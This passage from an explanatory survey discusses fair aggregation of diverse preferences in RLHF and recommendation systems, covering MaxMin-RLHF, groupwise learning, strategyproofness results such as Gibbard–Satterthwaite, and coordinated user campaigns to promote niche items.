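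### Separate reward models and maximin

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a separate reward model for each group, then training one assistant to raise the score of whichever group was worst off.

Their argument against a single reward model is a lower bound on its error. For a group that supplies a share *s* of the comparisons, the distance between the shared model's parameters and the group's own is at least

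*ε* × (1 − *s*) / (4*D*)

Here *ε* measures how distinctive the group's choices are, and *D* is a limit on the size of the features that describe an answer. The group's regret also has a lower bound, which rises with *ε* and falls with *s*. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce either bound. But the bounds are little help in judging how much worse the results get for very small groups, since 1 − *s* rises only from 0.75 to 0.98 when a group shrinks from 25% of the data to 2%.

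The method doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The developer picks a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. It then repeats two steps:

1. Assign each labeller to the model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each model on the comparisons of the labellers assigned to it.

In a test with 60 simulated labellers, 30 from each of two groups, this procedure assigned everyone to the correct group after four rounds. The procedure needs several comparisons from each person and a record of which ones came from the same person.

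The researchers also measured how a single reward model treats a shrinking minority. GPT-4 played the labellers, who had opposing tastes in answers:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the model already predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss. The majority gained far less than the minority lost.

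The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. On three datasets, judges using the minority's standards preferred its answers to the untrained assistant's 56–60% of the time, compared with 45–46% for assistants trained on a single reward model when the majority group was ten times larger. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size. When the single reward model did too, MaxMin-RLHF led by 2 to 8 percentage points for the minority. Each of these win rates has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test questions.

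In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) reran an experiment on film reviews with smaller minorities than the 2024 tables covered. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF treated the two groups similarly only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. Below that share, it optimized the minority's score using a poor model of their preferences, because each group's model learns only from that group's comparisons. A model's error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

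Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a small set of traits, such as brevity or politeness, from everyone's comparisons, and using each group's own data only to estimate how much it cares about each trait. A small group's data then has to determine only a few numbers instead of thousands. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's across tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue. The improvement depends on the groups caring about some of the same traits. If only B users care about a trait, the other users' comparisons reveal little about it.

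Neither method supplies the missing zero, although both decide who is worst off by comparing scores from different groups' reward models.

### Asking the people whose preferences the data represent badly

A developer can also reduce the noise at its source by choosing whose feedback to buy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who uses a language model to guess most people's preferences and can afford real labels for some of the comparisons. It defines a person's utility as one minus the average squared error of that person's labels in the training data. This measures how accurately the data represent someone, not how well the finished assistant serves them.

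Their objective adds up these utilities with welfare weights and the kind of curve described in the section on priority for the worst served. They write the exponent as *ρ*, which is 1 − *α*. The developer repeatedly buys the label with the largest expected gain, which is approximately

(expected error / *M*) × *w* × (*U* + 0.5)^(*ρ* − 1)

where *M* is the number of comparisons per person, *w* is the person's weight and *U* their current utility. Other language models estimate the error by predicting the same choice. After each purchase, the developer updates that person's utility, which lowers their priority for the next label if *ρ* is below 1. Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy rule finds the best set of labels for the estimated objective.

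With *ρ* at −5, reducing an error for someone at 0.75 counts about twice as much as an equal reduction for someone at 0.90. Doubling a person's welfare weight has about the same effect.

They tested the rule on invented people, called personas, with labels for 20% of the comparisons and a random tenth of the personas as a priority group. These are the utilities, in percent, for one of the four main collections:

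| Labels acquired | All personas | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20%, at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20%, greedy rule with equal weights and *ρ* = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20%, greedy rule with double weight for the priority group and *ρ* = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Buying labels where the errors were largest produced most of the improvement, even for the worst-served tenth. Some of the gain from prioritizing one group came from losses to others. When the researchers doubled the priority group's weight but kept *ρ* at 1, that group received over a third of all the labels, and the worst-served tenth did worse. Lowering *ρ* to −5 reversed part of that loss.

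The researchers then trained a language model on the mixed labels. On average, its predictions of preferences improved 75–86% as much as they would have with correct labels for every comparison, compared with 50–59% for the best rival method. The absolute lead over that rival was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. In the two collections where the researchers compared four settings of the weights and *ρ*, the choice changed each result by at most 0.13 points. The developer's choice of which labels to buy therefore affected the trained model, but the welfare priorities behind that choice had little effect. The "human" labels were synthetic, and real people may be slower to answer or less consistent.

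Better data can't resolve a real conflict of interest. If the utilities on the example page are already correct, P stays in first place no matter how much feedback B users give. Feedback would change the result only if it showed that the utilities were wrong, for instance that B users value R at more than 0.9.

### Serving groups differently

When the platform knows which group each user belongs to, it can drop the single objective and show each group the option it prefers. This is harder when groups overlap, because someone may be young, a parent and an expert at once but can get only one answer to a question. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 yes-or-no traits would require more than a million models, most with hardly any data.

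*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* offers a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) that avoids this. GLHF keeps one lottery over answers for each group. When a user arrives during training, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups and collects one comparison from the user. It uses the choice to adjust each of those lotteries and to give more influence to the ones that would have done better than the mix. The final system averages the mixes from all the rounds.

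With enough data, no fixed lottery would beat this system by much in comparisons made by any of the groups. The paper proves that each group then gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. The guarantee is much better for groups whose members agree. If they all share a favourite answer, and the system is allowed to show it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

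The amount of data required depends heavily on the size of the groups and only slightly on their number. A group with 1% of users needs about 25 times as many comparisons in total as a group with 25%.

The first test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. Each system learned from one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the group got roughly 93% and 78%, respectively, of what its best fixed lottery would have given it. Choosing a coffee at random had a distortion of 1.12, which was better than Nash learning and slightly worse than GLHF. The main benefit of knowing the groups was avoiding the harm that population-wide training did to some of them.

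In the second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74. In both tests, the researchers chose the groups after looking at part of the data, so other groups might benefit less.

When groups overlap, good results for every group don't guarantee an equally good result overall. Suppose three sets of users, A, B and C, are the same size, and one group contains A and B while another contains B and C. If only B gets a useful answer, half of each group is well served, but only a third of all users are.

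### Where personalisation is impossible or unwanted

A platform can't tailor a page to each viewer if everyone sees the same one, but it can rotate the items or give each group some of the places on a list. It still has to decide how large a share each group gets.

The platform may also not know which group a user belongs to, especially if the user is new or hasn't logged in. If it guesses, some B users will see P and get nothing. Guessing is better for B users on average than showing everyone R only if the platform recognises more than 60% of them, and better for A users only if it recognises more than 70%. Until then, the compromise item is the better default.

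GLHF requires data on users' group membership during and after training, and people may not want a platform to know or use some of the traits that define those groups. Inferring group membership from clicks doesn't solve this, because the inference can expose something a person chose not to reveal, such as an illness or a religion. Users who choose a feed without profiling have declined this kind of personalisation, so floors and weights for small groups remain useful on platforms that personalise for everyone else.

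In other cases the platform could personalise but shouldn't, because some of the possible answers are false. Two of the six answers about the sky were wrong, for example, though the personas rarely liked them best. On a more divisive subject, a system that follows each group's preferences could give a false answer to the people most inclined to believe it.

A developer can limit this by first removing false or dangerous answers, and then adapting the length, tone or level of detail to the user. Because the rules for what to remove apply to everyone, users who disagree about what counts as harassment, or about which medical risks an assistant should discuss, still share a single objective on those questions, even if everything else is personalised.

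## When users misreport or organise to change the result

The methods described so far treat ratings and clicks as honest reports of what people want. But someone who works out how a page combines them may get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

On the original example page, averaging over interactions gives group A 70% of the weight, and P beats R by 0.70 to 0.67. If the B users report that R is worth 1.0 to them instead of 0.6, R's score rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.79 and R wins. Each B user then gets a true value of 0.6 instead of 0. R would still win if only 11 of the 40 B users misreported this way.

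The A users can exaggerate too. Suppose the page counts each person once, so honest ratings put R first by 0.66 to 0.60. If every A user rates R 0, R can't score more than 0.40, even if every B user rates it 1. P wins, each A user gains 0.3, and the true average falls to 0.60. Once both groups exaggerate, the ratings no longer show that R is a good second choice for everyone.

Asking only for rankings doesn't prevent misreporting. Under Borda, P beats R by 120 points to 100, but R wins if at least 21 B users rank it above their real favourite, Q. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that annotators have a similar incentive when a reward model ranks answers by Borda score. Under a welfare floor, B users can instead gain by understating how much they like R, because the platform then shows it more often to reach their minimum.

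### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no user can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other users report. Voting theorists call such misreporting "manipulation", which *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* treats as a technical term that doesn't imply wrongdoing.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved that hardly any rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that choose a single item from users' rankings without using chance, and it lets users have any ranking. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

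- Some user can gain by misreporting in some situation.
- One user always gets their favourite among the possible results.
- At most two items can ever win.

Gibbard derived this from a more general theorem about games, which also covers other kinds of ballot, such as star ratings.

The theorem doesn't establish how often anyone could gain by misreporting. If the example page uses majority voting, nobody has a reason to lie, since the A users already get P and the B users can't outvote them. A platform can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping an assumption behind it. A majority vote between two items is strategyproof, and with more items the platform can limit the preferences it has to handle or let chance affect the result.

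### Medians on a line

Suppose five people want a chat assistant's answers to be 100, 200, 300, 600 and 800 words long. The average is 400 words and the median is 300. The person who wants 600 can raise the average to 600 by asking for 1,600, but the median would stay at 300. People who want more than 300 words can move the median only by asking for fewer than 300, which makes the result worse for them. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning no one can get a result they prefer by lying, if everyone likes a length less the further it is from their favourite.

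The preferences on the example page also have this shape. With 60 votes for P and 40 for Q, the median is P, the same result as majority voting. The B users gain nothing by voting for R.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a platform can add fixed ballots and keep the rule strategyproof. With 21 extra ballots for R, the middle ballot of the 121 is for R, so R wins. But the platform has to choose the number of extra ballots without looking at the users' reports, so it needs some other reason to think R is a good compromise. The items in most catalogues also vary in too many ways to fit on one line.

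### Following one user drawn at random

Random dictatorship picks one user at random and shows that person's favourite item. Nobody gains by lying, because a user's report matters only if they are picked, and then an honest report gets them the item they want most.

On the example page, random dictatorship is equally likely to draw each person, so P appears 60% of the time and Q 40%. A users get 0.6 on average and B users 0.4, so the average over all users is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always showing R would raise that average to 0.66 and make both groups better off, but random dictatorship never shows R because it is nobody's first choice.

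Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that if users submit rankings without ties, every strategyproof lottery is a random mix of rules that each either depend on only one user's ranking or can choose only between two fixed items. If the lottery must also never pick an item that everyone ranks below another, and there are at least three items, it must be a random mix of dictatorships. Maximal lotteries therefore can't be strategyproof in general. If a strategyproof rule must also never pick a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, it must always follow the same person.

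One of Gibbard's examples does better than random dictatorship here. It draws two items at random and holds a majority vote between them. The example page would show P two-thirds of the time and R one-third, for an average of 0.62. But on a longer list, the draw could produce two items that nobody likes.

If the platform draws a random row of the log instead of a random user, very active users are more likely to be chosen. Everyone then has a reason to click more, so the rule is no longer strategyproof.

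### Strategyproof training

Gibbard's theorem on lotteries lets people have any preferences. More rules are strategyproof if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. One family of such rules treats each question as a separate vote between two answers. These rules count only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. Examples include majority voting on each question and following the preferences of a randomly drawn person.

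These rules are strategyproof because a person's vote on one question doesn't affect the others and exaggerating has no effect, so the best they can do is vote honestly on each. Developers can also use random dictatorship without a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with some randomness in its answers can give each person the same expected welfare as separate models would, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

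As an earlier section explained, ordinary training on pooled labels has the same expected effect on welfare as following a randomly drawn labeller on each question. It is strategyproof if the training questions match those in use and labellers always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. If each labeller's share of the labels is also the same on every question, the result is a random dictatorship.

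When choices are partly random, users can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose a model chooses only between R and P, and each of the 60 A users and 40 B users labels equally often with a sharpness of 1. Honest labels make the model choose R 51% of the time. If the B users always pick R, this rises to 66%, and if the A users respond by always picking P, it falls to 40%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller in this situation always gains by exaggerating further, however much they already exaggerate.

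At a sharpness of 10, honest B users already choose R over P nearly every time, so they have almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. The randomness that lets a developer estimate how strong people's preferences are therefore also lets people exaggerate them.

The result applies to models that choose between two answers with the fitted probabilities. If the developer uses the fitted scores to pick the best of three or more answers, labellers again have the incentives that Borda creates.

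Random dictatorship can also lose almost all the welfare that a system could provide. Suppose half of an assistant's users strongly prefer a formal tone, the other half prefer a casual tone just as strongly, and everyone slightly prefers short answers. For each question, the assistant must choose between a formal and a casual answer, and either can be the shorter. Whichever user is drawn will choose by tone, so the assistant gives the shorter answer only half the time, and users do no better on average than with a coin toss. Always giving the shorter answer would help everyone a little without favouring either tone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such cases exist whatever chance each person has of being drawn, unless one person has all the welfare weight.

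Random dictatorship would lose less welfare with real people's preferences. The researchers estimated these preferences from people's choices in four areas, then compared average welfare under random dictatorship with the best attainable. They measured welfare as the improvement over a random choice between the two options.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority's average lead |
|---|---|---|
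| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chat assistants' answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Self-driving car dilemmas | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more, which is also where they have the most reason to misreport. But random dictatorship left the smallest differences in welfare between people when choices had almost no randomness. These calculations assume the recorded choices were honest, so they don't show how much welfare would be lost to misreporting under other rules.

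### Labellers who want to change the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport because they care how the finished model behaves. We can describe one of its examples in terms of detail and humour. The first labeller cares only about detail, and the second only about humour. They compare two answers, one with 0.5 of each quality and one with 0.75 of detail and no humour. With honest labels, the first answer has the higher total score, 1.0 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike humour as much as the second likes it, the two weights on humour cancel and the second answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller gains 0.25 from this, and the second loses 0.5.

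They show that MaxMin-RLHF, the method from the previous section that trains for the worst-off group, isn't strategyproof either. If a method maximises the average, a single labeller can, in the worst case, cause the loss of almost all the attainable welfare by claiming a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about.

With *k* labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best attainable average utility (1% with 100 labellers), however much data it has. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem implies that the method must either follow one labeller, whose favourite answer may be worthless to the rest, or choose between two fixed answers that may be nearly worthless to everyone.

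Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

The assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The example with detail and humour violates it because the more detailed answer is less funny. When the assumption holds and each labeller's comparisons cover everything the model might do, the most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller.

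If labellers are honest, the shortfall from the best average is at most about √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, *k* is the number of labellers and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Adding labellers reduces the first term but raises the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

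This guarantee also relies on the median labeller being close to the average one. When 60 of 100 people share one set of preferences, as on the example page, the median for every feature matches those preferences. The method then resists exaggeration by the other 40 mainly because their preferences don't affect the result.

### Majority users who promote minority items

Users sometimes misreport their preferences to help other people. Fedorova and colleagues describe campaigns on TikTok in which people deliberately interacted with posts by creators they believed the algorithm was suppressing. In the researchers' survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

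Their model is the table of ratings from the first section, in which the system discards patterns of taste below a cut-off in strength. A group of majority users gives a niche item a rating of *η*, although they have no personal interest in it. The fans of this item like nothing else. The campaign is certain to help them, without giving any majority user a worse recommendation, if *η* is lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite and

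cut-off² < min(*m*², *c* × *η*² + *f*) − *η* × √*n* × *v*

Here *m* is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, *c* is the number of participants, and *f* is the sum of the fans' squared ratings. There are *n* popular items, and *v* is the highest total rating that the participants give to any one of them.

Suppose 100 popular items each have 100 fans who rate only that item and give it a 1. A niche item has 25 such fans. Each popular item's pattern has a strength of √100 = 10 and the niche item's has a strength of √25 = 5, so a system with a cut-off of 7 discards the niche item. If one fan of each popular item also rates the niche item 0.8, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.64 × 100 + 25 − 0.8 × 10 × 1 = 81. This is more than 7² = 49, so the campaign succeeds. A rating of 0.5 would give only 45, which is too low for the guarantee.

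A campaign also works better when its members have different tastes. If all 100 participants are fans of the same popular item, the system treats the niche item as something that fans of the popular item also like. It then predicts that the niche item's own fans will rate the popular item about 0.50 and the niche one about 0.47, so it still recommends the popular item to them.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign in the Goodreads data. They chose ten young-adult authors whose books the model had often failed to recommend to interested readers. The simulated participants were 80% of the users for whom a correct recommendation would include one of the 30 most popular books. Each participant added a 2015 book by one of the ten authors to their shelf and interacted with older books by one, three or seven of the authors.

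Before the campaign, the model recommended these authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had shelved them. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90% for every author. It did not improve further when participants interacted with older books by more of the authors. The model's overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

This is a strong effect, but each author had only 10 to 26 test readers, and no real campaign is likely to involve 80% of the people who like popular books. The test also counted only readers who wanted the promoted books, so a model that recommended them to everyone would have scored just as well. Its mistakes would barely lower overall accuracy if those books seldom appeared among other readers' options.

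### Telling a campaign from an attack

Ratings alone can't show whether a campaign is legitimate. In the example with 100 participants, the table would look the same if one company controlled all 100 accounts. Fedorova and colleagues leave the effect of bots to future research.

A platform can look at who controls the accounts. Fake accounts give one person many votes, which undermines any attempt to count people equally, so a platform has good reason to remove them whatever they promote. Real people who agree to click on the same item still have one vote each. Their clicks don't reflect their personal taste, but may accurately reflect what they want other people to see.

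The platform could also test a campaign's effect by showing the promoted item to a random sample of the users who would now get it, showing the rest the previous recommendation, and comparing how satisfied the two groups are. If the item's intended audience likes it better, the campaign has corrected an error in the system. This test measures the effect on readers, whatever the participants' motives, but a false story that people enjoy would also pass. Rules about harmful content have to deal with such stories separately.

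Fedorova and colleagues argue that platforms needn't design their systems to prevent such campaigns. In their model, a successful campaign improves recommendations and adds engagement, which a platform can sell to advertisers. The improvement in recommendations is the more persuasive reason, because bots would add engagement too. Their guarantee covers only campaigns that raise an item's ratings. The A users could just as easily organise to give Q bad ratings and hide it from the B users, and a platform that accepts campaigns to raise ratings as expression needs a reason to reject this one. One possible reason is that raising an item's ratings gives some users an item they want without making anyone else's recommendations worse, while hiding Q takes away an item the B users want.

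Organised promotion by real people therefore seems worth allowing, with a limit on how much any one account can add. If a platform finds that a campaign has helped niche readers, it can also fix the underlying problem, for example by lowering the cut-off, so that those readers don't depend on volunteers.

Better ways to report preferences would reduce the need to misreport. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to open an item but stay on it by impulse, while the platform tries to maximise the time they spend. To get better recommendations later, they have to turn down tempting items now, which is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. This signal would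 help B users who want less of P in their own feeds, but it wouldn't give A users a direct way to say that B users should see more of Q.
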